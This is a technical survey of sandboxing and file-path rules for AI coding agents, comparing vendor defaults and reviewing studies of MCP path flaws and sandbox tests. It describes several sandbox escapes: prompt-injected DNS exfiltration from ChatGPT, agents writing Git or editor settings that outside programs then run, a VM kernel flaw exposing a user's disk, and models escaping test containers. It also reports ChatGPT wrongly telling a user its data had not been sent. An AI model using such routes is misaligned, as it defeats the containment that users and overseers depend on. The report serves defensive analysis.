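AppArmor can also interfere with an agent's sandbox. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, its default policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Anthropic provides an AppArmor profile that lifts this restriction for the program at `/usr/bin/bwrap`. The profile is itself a path rule, so it wouldn't cover a copy of bubblewrap installed elsewhere.

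### Default file rules in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it, so a new installation is not confined to the user's project. Until then, leaving the working directory only triggers a permission prompt, and Anthropic notes that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user can. Lecture slides from UT Austin list the belief that a newly installed agent is already confined to the project among common misunderstandings. Codex, however, turns its sandbox on by default.

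The table compares shell commands in the two products once the sandbox is on, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's from June:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer |
| Can write | The working directory, directories the user has added, and a temporary directory | The workspace, which includes temporary directories such as `/tmp` |
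| Protected inside the writable area | Its own settings, editor settings, shell start-up files, and Git's hooks and configuration | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` |
| On Windows, outside the Linux subsystem | Runs commands without a sandbox | Uses a separate Windows sandbox |

These are the defaults for a project where Codex is allowed to write. If a folder isn't under version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

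In Su and Wen's terms, both products keep W small but make R almost the whole disk. The default rules therefore protect files from damage much better than they protect secrets. A practical reason for the large R is that compilers and other tools read libraries and settings from all over the disk.

The protected files are the ones that could weaken the sandbox later, such as the agent's own settings. According to Anthropic, an allow rule can't remove this protection in Claude Code. Only turning off file restrictions altogether lifts it, and a project's own settings can't do that. Codex lets users override the protection of `.codex` in a custom profile.

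Codex restricts `.git` more than Claude Code, which leaves most of the directory writable and so lets a sandboxed command create a commit. Codex makes the whole directory read-only, so creating a commit should require the user's approval. This also prevents a command from rewriting the project's history unnoticed.

### Adding a rule against reading

Claude Code builds its sandbox from both its permission rules and its sandbox settings. A permission rule that denies reading `.env` blocks the built-in Read tool and, because Claude Code adds the rule to the sandbox, shell commands too. A deny rule in the sandbox settings blocks only shell commands, so a user who wants to block both needs the permission rule. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files, so each one needs an entry, though a single setting can block reading in the home directory and other places that hold user files.

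Permission rules and the sandbox's read rules also resolve conflicts differently. A deny rule always overrides an allow rule in the permission system, while the sandbox applies the read rule with the narrower path, so an employee could allow reads in part of a directory that the employer had denied. The University of Vermont therefore tells its staff to use a permission rule, set by the organisation, for paths that Claude should never touch. Anthropic also offers a setting that makes Claude Code ignore read exceptions that employees add.

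Codex has permission profiles, which OpenAI still described as a beta feature in June. A profile marks each path as read, write or deny. Here too, the rule for the narrower path overrides the broader one, so a user can deny `~/Documents` and still allow writing in `~/Documents/codex`. If two rules name the same path, deny overrides write and write overrides read. But Codex ignores the default profile if it finds one of the older sandbox settings anywhere in the active configuration, so a forgotten line in an old settings file can disable a rule that was protecting a secret.

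### When the sandbox can't start

The operating system can enforce a path rule only if the sandbox is running. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs bubblewrap, and if bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default. An organisation can make it refuse to start instead. The default lets people keep working, but it is a poor choice for anyone who relies on the sandbox, because a missing package then removes the whole boundary.

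Sometimes bubblewrap is installed but can't set up the sandbox, which can happen inside a container. The command then fails, and Claude may try to run it again outside the sandbox. The user isn't always asked first, because an allow rule for a command also approves running it unsandboxed. Someone who has approved every use of a download program has therefore also approved running it without file restrictions. Users can disable these retries with a setting, but until version 2.1.285, a project's own settings could turn them back on.

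OpenAI warns that Codex's sandbox may not work in a container that blocks the features it needs. In that case, OpenAI advises making the container the boundary and running Codex inside it with full access. The documentation doesn't specify whether Codex refuses commands or runs them unconfined when the sandbox fails unexpectedly, so an organisation that depends on the sandbox should test this case.

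### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock for agents that run many short commands. A container can take hundreds of milliseconds to start, and an agent may launch dozens of programs a minute, so the delay becomes noticeable.

Sandlock gives the kernel every rule it can settle before the command starts, including which directories the command may read and write. The kernel enforces these rules through Landlock and a seccomp filter, which blocks chosen system calls. A supervisor outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which server it contacts. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the operation. It also refuses to run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, where Landlock lacks features that Sandlock needs.

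On a computer with a six-core processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the time needed to run a trivial command. Docker's total time was roughly 44 times Sandlock's. The Redis database handled about as many requests under Sandlock as it did unconfined, but only about 76% as many under Docker. These figures are for fixed rules and don't include Sandlock's optional copy-on-write mode, in which the supervisor intercepts file operations and saves changes separately until the user accepts or discards them. That mode offers some protection inside the workspace, where the path rule allows everything.

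Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforced its policies, and all ten gave the right result. Six concerned files. For example, a command could read a directory only if it had permission. The checks show that the basic rules work, but Sandlock's own developers chose them, and none was a determined attempt to break out. The start-up figure is easier to accept, since applying a few kernel rules is much less work than preparing a container. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine where hostile customers share hardware, because Sandlock offers no protection against a flaw in the host's kernel.

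### Absent files and hidden files

A sandbox can keep code from reading a file by leaving the file out, so that no path leads to it, or by leaving it in and blocking access. ChatGPT's container leaves out the host's files. On a laptop, Landlock can block access to a key and bubblewrap can cover a directory with an empty one, but the key and the original directory are still there. If a control fails and code gains administrator powers inside the sandbox, it may be able to uncover a hidden file, but those powers don't help it open a file that was left out.

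Claude Code has an option between the two, called masking. On Linux, a sandboxed command that opens a masked credential file gets a copy with a placeholder instead of the secret. When the command contacts an approved server, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real value, so the command can log in without holding the secret. But if the user gives a pattern to locate the secret and it matches nothing in the file, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable.

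Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works on files in folders the user connects, runs its agent on a Mac inside a Linux virtual machine. This would normally keep the rest of the Mac's files out of reach, but in July 2026 The Hacker News reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had found the Mac's entire disk mounted inside the virtual machine with read and write permission. Only the virtual machine's administrator account could see the mount. The agent's commands ran under an ordinary account, so only the account privileges inside the virtual machine separated them from the user's other files.

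A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let an ordinary program gain administrator privileges. The researchers connected one folder and sent the agent a short message, and it read and wrote files across the Mac without a permission prompt. The agent could access whatever the user's account could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people running Cowork locally had been exposed.

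The second kernel gave files on the shared disk no extra protection, because code only had to compromise the kernel inside the virtual machine to reach them. Two months earlier, Anthropic had argued for keeping credentials out of the sandbox altogether, but local Cowork sessions put them inside it.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a fix, according to The Hacker News, but the latest version of Cowork ran the agent in the cloud by default, where the user's disk is not present. The article calls the flaw patched, probably because of this change, since it adds that people who chose to run Cowork locally were still exposed.

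Updating the virtual machine's kernel would remove this flaw, but Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI expects others like it to keep appearing. The company recommends sharing only the folders the user has connected, or at least making the shared disk read-only. With the first change, an attacker could still have administrator powers inside the virtual machine but couldn't open any other files on the Mac. The second would prevent damage to the Mac, but an attacker could still read the keys.

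## What have independent tests of path checks and sandboxes measured?

Researchers found most of the known path flaws one at a time, by reading one program's code or exploring one product, as Park and others did with ChatGPT. A single find shows that a mistake can happen but not how often it does, and someone who finds no way out of a sandbox may have stopped too early. Since 2025, several groups have measured more systematically, some by looking for faulty path checks across many programs and others by running a fixed set of tests from inside a sandbox.

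The October 2026 survey of MCP servers by Huang and colleagues is the most directly relevant to path checks. A local MCP server usually runs with all of the user's permissions, and approving a tool call doesn't limit which files the server opens. Without a sandbox, only the server's own path check prevents a request from reading the user's keys.

### From 21,097 listings to 10,304 findings

Huang and colleagues collected listings from nine registries, the sites where developers publish MCP servers. Most listings dropped out before the analysis could begin, for example because the code was unavailable or the server wouldn't start:

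| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings in the nine registries | 21,097 |
| Open-source listings | 17,919 |
| Local servers left after removing copies, archived projects and remote services | 7,222 |
| Servers that started, listed their tools and received a category | 4,806 |
| Servers with results from the code analysis | 4,292 |
| Servers with at least one suspected path flaw | 2,818 |

Of the servers with results, 65.7% had at least one suspected flaw. This isn't an estimate for MCP servers in general, because only a fifth of the listings produced results and a single registry supplied 84% of the servers that started. The sample also consists almost entirely of Python and Node.js programs, since about 86% of the Python servers started but only 12% of the Rust servers did.

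A language model analyzed the code. It identified each tool that takes a path, traced the path to where the server opens a file, and looked for a check in between. It then sorted most of the suspected flaws into five categories: missing checks, checks that compare only the start of a path, checks that mishandle web-style addresses, checks that leave time for someone to change a link, and checks that rely on a denylist.

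The analysis produced 10,304 findings. Missing checks made up 36.4% of them, the four kinds of flawed check together made up 61.6%, and a few specialised rules account for the rest. Prefix comparison is one of the four kinds of flawed check. It accounts for less than 36.4% of the findings, because missing checks were the largest single category.

Each finding is a place in the code that a developer would repair. A faulty function shared by ten tools counts as one finding, but the same mistake copied into ten tools may count as ten. The percentages therefore describe faulty places in code, and they depend heavily on the quarter of flagged projects that produced more than half of the findings.

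In a hand-labelled sample, the model caught 141 of the 142 flawed checks and raised 7 false alarms among the other 155. It also flagged both known flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem server, the sibling-directory match and the mishandled symbolic link. But a flawed check doesn't always let a request read a private file, and some of the findings about web-style addresses don't involve local files.

Missing checks were disproportionately common in Python servers, and flawed checks in Node.js servers. Python accounted for 42.6% of all findings but 53.8% of the missing checks, while Node.js accounted for 54.3% of all findings but 57% to 63% of each kind of flawed check. Huang and colleagues attribute the flawed Node.js checks to the lack of a path-confining function in the official TypeScript toolkit, which leaves developers to write their own checks and often get them wrong.

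That is plausible, but the survey didn't compare developers with and without such a function, and the difference for Node.js is fairly small. Python fits the explanation less well, because its official toolkit includes such a function and many Python servers still had no check. Some of those servers may be older than the function, and others may not call it.

In the survey, 2,131 of the 4,806 servers that received a category showed some sign of being able to use files, and 787 of these were not classed as file servers. This isn't a flaw in itself, since many programs save data for ordinary reasons. But an organisation that reviewed only the servers classed as file servers would miss more than a third of those that showed signs of file access.

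### The same request with and without a sandbox

Huang and colleagues tested which suspected flaws were real by running some of the servers and sending them requests. They chose tools that take a path, can plausibly return a file's contents, and run on a local machine.

The researchers first had to decide which files each tool was meant to reach. Opening a file outside the project is a violation for a Git tool set up for one repository, but not for a general file tool that the user has allowed to open anything. A language model drafted a boundary for each tool from the command that starts the server, the tool's arguments and its description. The team's software then widened the boundary to include other files the server needed, according to its source code. The final boundary normally allowed reading and writing in the working directory, but only reading in the program's libraries and the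 system directories it depends on.

The software then planted a fake credential file outside the boundary and a harmless file inside it. A bad request asks for the credential, and a good request asks for the harmless file. Each tool went through three cases:

1. The bad request runs without a sandbox. The tool's response must contain the planted credential.
2. The good request runs inside a sandbox that enforces the boundary. It must succeed, and the sandbox must not deny anything.
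3. The bad request from the first case runs again inside the sandbox. The credential must not appear in the response.

The software reset the files between cases, so the sandbox should be the only difference between the first case and the third. The second case rules out the possibility that the sandbox kept the credential out of the response only by stopping the server from working at all.

The survey confirmed 150 cases, each pairing one tool with one boundary. In 136 of them, the evidence was the exact text of the planted credential. In the other 14, it was another sign, such as a changed file or the output of an outside program.

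In 38 of the 150 cases, the bad request defeated a check that the developer had written, while the other 112 didn't involve defeating one. This reverses the pattern in the code analysis, where flawed checks outnumbered missing ones. Flawed checks may be harder to exploit, since even a poor check stops some requests. The team's choice of tools could also explain part of the reversal, because it favoured tools that return the contents of local files. The numbers 150 and 10,304 count different things, and the team didn't test every finding, so dividing the first by the second would not give the share of findings that are real.

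A plain path was enough in 144 of the 150 bad requests. In the other six, the tool accepted the path only as part of a correctly formatted document, and all six were among the 38 that defeated a check. A developer who tests a check only with plain paths could therefore miss a flaw in a tool that reads paths from documents.

The team reported 13 groups of findings to developers, including the flaws in Anthropic's Git server. It prioritized servers whose developers had written a check that failed or had promised a narrow scope that the code did not enforce, because developers can fix those problems without changing MCP itself.

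### Why 150 out of 150 isn't a success rate

Huang and colleagues conclude that operating-system isolation "reliably enforces least-privilege boundaries" without disrupting normal use of the tools. The sandbox contained all 150 cases, but the study counted only cases that the sandbox contained.

For each tool that the team tested, let a, b and c be 1 if the tool passed the first, second and third case respectively, and 0 if it did not. The number of confirmed cases is the sum of a·b·c over all the tools, which is 150. The containment rate, among tools that leaked without the sandbox and still worked inside it, is

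containment rate = Σ a·b·c / Σ a·b.

The 150 cases include only leaks that the sandbox contained. If it had failed to contain another 50, the survey would still have reported 150 cases, but the containment rate would have been 150 out of 200, or 75%.

The claim about normal use has the same problem, because any tool that the sandbox broke failed the second case and dropped out of the count. One successful request is also weak evidence that a tool still works, since a user might need many of its other functions.

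The true containment rate may well be high. The survey used nono, which enforces its rules through Seatbelt on macOS, and the team had placed the credential outside the permitted directories. For it to leak, Seatbelt or nono would have had to fail, or the boundary would have had to be wrong. But this argument depends on how Seatbelt works, and would be just as strong without the survey. The survey adds 150 demonstrations that a request can succeed against a tool on its own and fail once the operating system enforces the rule. All of them used one version of one sandbox on macOS, so they are not evidence about Landlock or bubblewrap on Linux.

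The third case also accepted two kinds of result. Some responses included an explicit denial from the operating system. Others were empty or lacked the credential, which doesn't show which operation the sandbox blocked. The server might also have failed for some other reason. The success of the good request makes that less likely, but that request may have used different code.

A larger doubt is that the team did not measure how accurate the boundaries were. The survey may have counted legitimate access as a vulnerability where a boundary was too narrow, or missed a real vulnerability where it was too wide. The evidence is stronger for the 38 cases that defeated a check, because a developer who writes a check has shown that some files are off limits. A tool's name is much weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues cite a tool called `read_build_log`, whose name suggests a limit but not which directories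 it covers.

The survey mostly looked for tools that read files they shouldn't, so it doesn't show how many could change such files. In one separate test, a tool wrote a file outside its storage directory, and the sandbox blocked the same request when the team repeated it. Servers without a confirmed case may still be unsafe, because the software stopped after a limited number of attempts and could miss an effect that didn't appear in the response.

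### Tests of live servers and published flaws

The survey left out servers that run on somebody else's machine. Padilla (2026) tested these over the internet in *Exposed by Design*. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 public MCP servers, tested 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Several servers had path traversal flaws, which let a request reach a file outside the intended directory. The 68 also included other flaws, such as ways to send commands to a database, so the total is weak evidence of how common path flaws are.

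Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands and had no access controls. On a server with such a tool, a path check in a file tool offers little protection.

Tests of public servers are hard to repeat because the servers change quickly. Of the servers that Padilla confirmed in the third round of tests, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Some of the worst cases may have disappeared because their owners fixed or shut them down, but a second researcher would still be testing a different set of servers.

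*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 entries in the CVE catalogue and narrowed them to 24 that concerned MCP, as of February 2026. Most of the 24 were path traversal, command injection or remote code execution flaws. The last two kinds let an attacker run commands or programs. The catalogue contains only flaws that someone has found and reported. Huang and colleagues' 150 cases suggest that it is far from complete, although several of those cases may come from the same server.

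### SandboxEval

Tests of a path check ask whether a request can get past a tool. If the model can run its own code, the more useful test is to run code inside the sandbox and record what it can do. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, wrote 51 short Python tests for this purpose:

| What the tests try to do | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Collect information about the system, its directories and its files | 19 |
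| Create, change, run or delete files, or alter their permissions | 17 |
| Contact the outside world, for example by email or file transfer | 8 |
| Cause damage, for example by filling the disk or shutting down the system | 7 |

The tests ran on Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems that may have to run code written by a model. Its set-up resembles a hosted product's. Each job runs in its own gVisor container under an ordinary user account. Dyff also blocks nearly all network traffic, limits each job's computing power, and provides data only as a read-only copy.

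The code could read files in `/usr`, `/opt`, `/lib`, `/lib64`, `/sys`, `/proc` and `/tmp`, but had write access only in `/proc` and `/tmp`. It could not open the administrator's home directory or change the ownership or permissions of system files. A search ten levels deep found 527 readable files, 5,901 writable files and 7,122 executable ones. Most programs that a user can run are also readable, yet the search found far fewer readable files than executable ones, so it may have put each file in only one group.

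A sandbox can be working properly even when a test produces a long list of readable files. The files in `/usr` and `/lib` are mostly programs and libraries that the job needs, and they belong to the container. Rabin and colleagues went through the list to confirm that no directory offered an easy route to the host. Tests can show what code can reach, but a person who knows the system has to decide whether that access is appropriate.

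The most useful discovery in Dyff was that the container's environment variables, the named values a process receives when it starts, included keys and network addresses. A directory rule for the workspace would not have kept these from the code, because the process already had them. The team then reviewed whether the container needed them.

For comparison, the researchers ran some of the tests on an ordinary research laptop, where every attempt to contact the outside world succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. This makes Dyff's results more convincing because it shows that the tests can succeed without a sandbox.

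To avoid damaging a system in active use, the researchers didn't run most of the tests that would change files. Instead, they checked the user's access rights and inferred what would have happened. Another control, such as a Landlock rule, could still refuse a write that those rights allow, so the "writable" files are ones that the code could probably have changed. The researchers also didn't try to exploit flaws in gVisor or the host's kernel. Their tests therefore show that Dyff's settings did roughly what its developers intended, but not whether a determined attacker could escape.

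### What code can learn about the host

The Linux kernel generates most of the contents of `/proc` and `/sys` when a process reads them, so they aren't stored on disk. If the sandbox doesn't substitute its own values, a path inside the container can return information about the host.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, looked for such leaks in five products for running untrusted code, all installed on the same machine with default settings. On each product, they ran 28 checks that compared values seen inside the sandbox, such as the processor's name, with the host's. They also tested whether code could reach 14 system features associated with past sandbox escapes or privilege-escalation flaws.

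| Product | Type of isolation | Leaks in 28 checks | Risky features reachable, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Small virtual machine | 0 | 7 |
| microsandbox | Small virtual machine | 0 | 11 |
| Arrakis | Small virtual machine | 1 | 12 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 2 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | 10 | 11 |

What leaked depended largely on the type of isolation. Daytona's container shares the host's kernel, so it exposed the host's kernel version, total memory and disk serial numbers. None of the leaks exposed a user's documents or keys, but an attacker could still use the kernel version to find known flaws that may work, and a serial number to identify the same machine later.

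A rule that limited code to the workspace could hide these values, but it would also block parts of `/proc` and `/sys` that ordinary programs use. Virtual machines avoid most of the problem because their own kernel fills in these files. Arrakis's one leak, the processor's name, came from a default setting that an operator can change.

In SandboxEval, Rabin and colleagues concluded that the system information they could read on Dyff was generally confined to the container. But Dyff uses gVisor, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov later found that gVisor revealed the host's total memory. Both findings could be correct, since Dyff may have used a different version or different settings. The later study's method is better at detecting leaks, though, because it compared each value with the host's, while SandboxEval's tests record whether code can obtain a value.

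The order is different in the last column, where gVisor left the fewest risky features within reach and Arrakis, a virtual machine, left the most. An attacker could exploit a reachable feature only if there were also a flaw behind it, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not combine their results into one ranking. They did not try to break out of any of the products. They also assumed that one organisation was running code on its own machines. A company that serves many customers on shared hardware would need other tests to find out whether one customer's code can reach another's files.

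How a product configures its isolation technology can matter as much as which technology it uses. Daytona starts its containers in a Docker mode that turns off several protections, and operators can restore them only by changing Daytona's source code.

### Tests of models

Some benchmarks with similar names test the model rather than the sandbox. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) and *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models complied with requests to misuse the environment where their code runs. These rates don't show whether a sandbox holds, because a refusal leaves the sandbox untested and a strong sandbox can contain the code of a model that complies.

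*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 test environments with known weaknesses planted in them. In the original tests, the best models escaped in about half of their attempts. In a 2026 update, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped from every environment at least once.

### The tests compared

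| What the test examined | Who ran it | What it found | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path checks in local MCP servers | Huang and colleagues | Suspected flaws in 2,818 of 4,292 servers; 150 confirmed cases, of which 38 defeated a check | How often a sandbox contains such requests, or how common flaws are in servers that wouldn't run |
| Public MCP servers | Padilla | 68 vulnerabilities in 414 servers, including path traversal | How common path flaws are in servers on users' own computers |
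| MCP flaws in the CVE catalogue | *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* | 24 flaws, with path traversal among the main kinds | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| What code can do inside Dyff | Rabin and colleagues | Write access only in `/proc` and `/tmp`; keys exposed in environment variables | Whether an attacker could exploit a flaw to escape |
| Five sandbox products with default settings | Andronchik and Lokhmakov | Between 0 and 10 leaks of information about the host | Whether the products keep customers apart or resist a real attack |
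| Models' responses to requests to exhaust memory, disk space or processor time | Chua | Seven models refused between 0.5% and 7.1% of requests | Whether a sandbox protects files |
| Models' responses to requests to attack a code interpreter | Bhatt and colleagues | Models complied with between 13% and 47% of requests | Whether the attacks would have worked |
| Models' ability to escape from weakened containers | Marchand and colleagues | About half of attempts succeeded at first; a later model escaped from all 18 environments | How often models escape from a patched and well-configured sandbox |

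## What harm remains possible when the file restriction holds?

A path rule that works perfectly lets sandboxed code read only permitted files and change only files in the workspace, which is the guarantee Su and Wen aimed for. This guarantee covers the sandboxed process and the programs it starts. It doesn't control where the contents of a permitted file go next, ensure that the user wanted a permitted change, or limit what programs outside the sandbox do with files and requests from inside it. Security researchers have demonstrated harm through each of these gaps.

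### Permitted data can leave

OpenAI designed ChatGPT's container to have no direct internet access, but in March 2026 Check Point Research reported that data could still get out. The container blocked ordinary connections, but programs in it could still look up domain names through DNS, the system that translates a name such as `example.com` into a numerical address. A lookup passes the requested name to outside servers, so a program can send data out in the name and receive data in the reply.

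The attack began with one malicious prompt, which a user might copy from a web page that offered productivity tips or promised to unlock paid features. After that, every new message in the conversation could leak. Depending on the prompt, the leak could include the user's own words, text from uploaded files, or the model's conclusions about them. A conclusion can be more useful to an attacker than the document behind it, and it is shorter, so it is easier to send through a channel that carries little data.

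An attacker could also put the instructions in a custom GPT, so that the victim only had to open it. The researchers built one that acted as a personal doctor. In their demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name and described some symptoms. The researchers' server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment. ChatGPT never asked for approval, and when the user asked, it said the data hadn't been sent anywhere. According to Check Point, the model assumed its environment couldn't send data out, so it didn't recognise the transfer as one.

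The same channel let an attacker send commands into the container and receive the results. Neither appeared in the conversation, where ChatGPT's safety checks apply. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, over five weeks before Check Point published.

A path rule doesn't address this flaw, because the laboratory results were in a file that the code was supposed to read, the user's messages weren't files, and a name lookup is a network request. Path rules were also irrelevant when custom GPTs could read files from a user's other conversations.

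Limiting outgoing traffic is the control that applies here. NVIDIA wants sandboxes to block connections except to known destinations, and to send name lookups only to designated DNS servers. Designating servers may not be enough, because ChatGPT's leak travelled through legitimate DNS servers. A trusted server helps only if it also blocks lookups of unfamiliar names.

Local agents also limit network access. Codex gives commands none by default, and Claude Code's sandbox asks the user the first time a command needs a new domain. But Anthropic warns that approving a domain as broad as `github.com` can let data leave the sandbox. Anyone, including an attacker, can open an account there. Claude Code's built-in proxy also allows or blocks connections based on the server name the command supplies, without decrypting the traffic, so hostile code may be able to disguise its destination. An organisation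 that needs more protection can use its own proxy to decrypt and inspect connections.

The file rule still determines how much can leak. Under both products' default read rules, allowing a single badly chosen domain can expose SSH keys as well as the project. Less can leak from the cloud version of Codex. OpenAI says it makes user-configured secrets available only while the environment installs software and removes them before the agent starts.

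Files also leave a laptop during normal use. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that Claude Code sends the user's prompts and the files it reads to Anthropic or another model provider, with or without a sandbox. A company whose files must stay on its own machines therefore needs a rule against Claude Code reading them, even if it controls the network well.

### Permitted files can be altered

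Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, planted a background program in a ChatGPT session. The program changed only files it was allowed to change, but it could replace the links in uploaded Word and Excel files with links to phishing sites. The user would then get back a familiar document with a few altered link addresses.

OpenAI's sandbox stops such a program when the session ends, but Park notes that a session can last several hours. People also email finished documents to colleagues or post them on internal wikis, so the bad links can reach readers who have never used ChatGPT. Scanning for known malicious code may not help much, because an attacker can write the program differently each time.

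If OpenAI wants users to save their results in the upload directory, it can't solve this by making that directory read-only. Park recommends validating data on its way out of the sandbox as well as on its way in. This should work well for a document the user only wanted summarised, since any change to it is suspect. If the user asked for edits, a comparison with the original shows what changed but not which changes the user wanted. A product could keep every upload read-only and have the code save edited copies elsewhere. That would preserve the original, but the copy could still contain a phishing link.

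On a developer's laptop, the files at risk are mostly source code. OpenAI advises Codex users to work on a separate branch in version control, commit often so they can undo changes in small steps, and review the differences before accepting them. Git can restore only committed work, so these steps don't protect a folder of spreadsheets that isn't under version control.

### Permitted files can take effect outside

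Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, summarise several months of tests by the company Pillar Security on four local coding agents: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent had no need to break the sandbox. It wrote something that a program outside later ran, loaded or treated as safe. Pillar groups its seven findings into four failure modes:

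- sandbox profiles that allow whatever their authors didn't think to forbid;
- workspace settings that other programs run as code;
- lists of "safe" commands that consider a command's name but not what it will do;
- background services with broad powers outside the sandbox.

Pillar sells a product that tracks which programs use the files an agent has written, and its posts recommend that kind of monitoring. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its prediction of thousands more such flaws. The interest matters less for the seven findings, since Cursor and OpenAI fixed most of the flaws reported to them and Google classed both Antigravity reports as valid.

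The second failure mode is the hardest for a path rule to handle, because a software project contains many files that control what other programs do. One settings file may specify a command that an editor runs when somebody opens the project, and another may specify which helper program Git starts. Developers are used to assuming that a colleague wrote these files, but an agent can now write them too.

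Three of the findings followed this pattern closely. In the first, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, a record in the US National Vulnerability Database, Cursor could run hook commands from a workspace settings file without separate user approval. Claude Code uses that file, so a rule protecting only Cursor's own settings would not have covered it. In the second, the agent altered a copy of Python stored in the project, and Cursor's Python extension ran that copy while looking for available versions. In the third, Antigravity's agent wrote a task file that the editor later ran automatically.

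### Git data under another name

To protect Git's settings file, Cursor's sandbox profile on macOS blocked writes to any path ending in `/.git/config`. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4* (Cohen, 2026) explains that Git doesn't require its data directory to be named `.git`, and the rule didn't match a settings file in a directory with a different name. The agent could therefore write settings that named a program, and Git ran that program when Cursor's own Git extension, which ran outside the sandbox, inspected the new repository.

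The second settings file was a separate file with the same function as the protected one, not another name for it like a symbolic link or an alternative spelling. Resolving its path would therefore not have revealed a match. The danger came from how Git used the file, which a rule based on names did not address.

Cohen proposes two fixes. The sandbox should protect the settings and hooks that Git will use, wherever they are, and the editor should not run helper programs from an agent-created repository until the user confirms that the repository is trustworthy. Codex already does part of the first. If `.git` at the top of the workspace is a file pointing to another directory, Codex makes that directory read-only as well.

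Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0. It had fixed an earlier flaw in version 2.5, in February 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) attributes that earlier flaw to inadequate protection of Git settings, including hooks. The repetition suggests that adding paths to a list is a poor way to keep up with a program as configurable as Git.

NVIDIA is stricter about the agent's own settings. It wants products to block every change an agent tries to make to them, including changes inside the workspace, with no prompt that lets the user approve one. The user would have to edit the file by hand. One reason is that a malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

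A sandbox can fail to protect files created after it starts. Anthropic offers a separate sandbox runtime that confines the whole Claude Code program, including its file tools and MCP servers. It blocks writes to Git's hooks, the project's MCP settings and shell start-up files at the top of the project. On macOS, it checks each write when it occurs, so the protection extends to repositories that the session creates. On Linux, it builds its list of protected paths only once, at launch, and Anthropic advises users to review anything created during an unattended run.

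No list can cover the code the agent was asked to write. If an agent writes a test and the developer runs it in an ordinary terminal, the test has all the developer's permissions. The developer has to read the test first or run it in a sandbox too. Cohen and colleagues recommend sandboxing helper programs in general, under the same policy as the agent where possible.

The sandboxes stopped the agents from writing directly to the rest of the disk, so an attacker had to rely on a particular extension, setting or service being present. The conclusion that an agent able to write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place" therefore goes too far.

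### An open profile and a safe-looking command

A Seatbelt profile can allow or deny everything by default. Antigravity's allowed everything except the operations it listed. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1*, found that the list omitted an operation that code could use to get a program started outside the sandbox, where none of the file rules applied.

Lisichkin recommends starting from a profile that denies everything. He admits that this is tedious, because a program may hang for no obvious reason until its developers work out which system service they forgot to allow. The advantage, as with other allowlists, is that an omission tends to show up as a broken feature.

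Codex had the third failure mode. It treated `git show` as safe because it normally only displays information, but some arguments can make Git write files or start other programs. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a reward for a high-severity flaw. In its strictest approval mode, Codex now asks the user before running Git with options that redirect output or override settings.

The fixes for the seven findings vary considerably:

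| Product | What allowed the escape | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook commands in a workspace settings file | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A copy of Python in the project | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings under an unexpected name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex | A Git command on the safe list | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | A profile that allowed everything by default | Google downgraded the report and did not patch |
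| Antigravity | A task file that the editor ran | Google downgraded the report and did not patch |
| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called it informational; Gemini CLI's team considered the risk documented |

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Antigravity has no patch. It also reports that three vendors have issued patches, but the four products come from only three vendors, including Google, which makes Antigravity.

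Google said it downgraded the flaws because they are difficult to exploit. An attacker would need to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a repository containing a hidden prompt injection. This reasoning is fair for the open profile, where the attack worked only if the user had turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and had set commands to run without approval. It is less convincing for the task file, where the attack bypassed Secure Mode. Developers also often open unfamiliar repositories, and those who let commands run without approval rely most on the sandbox.

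Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Forever Security tested the built-in browsers of five coding assistants. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a web page stored in a malicious project could read the rest of the disk once the developer clicked a link to it. Codex didn't restrict such pages to the project folder, and the other two had a folder check that didn't cover all of a page's code. A sandbox around the agent's commands doesn't prevent this, because the browser reads the files rather than a command.

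Both companies declined Forever's reports because the developer had agreed to trust the project folder. Anthropic did, however, accept a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, so everyone agrees to trust the folder. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

### A service outside can act for the code inside

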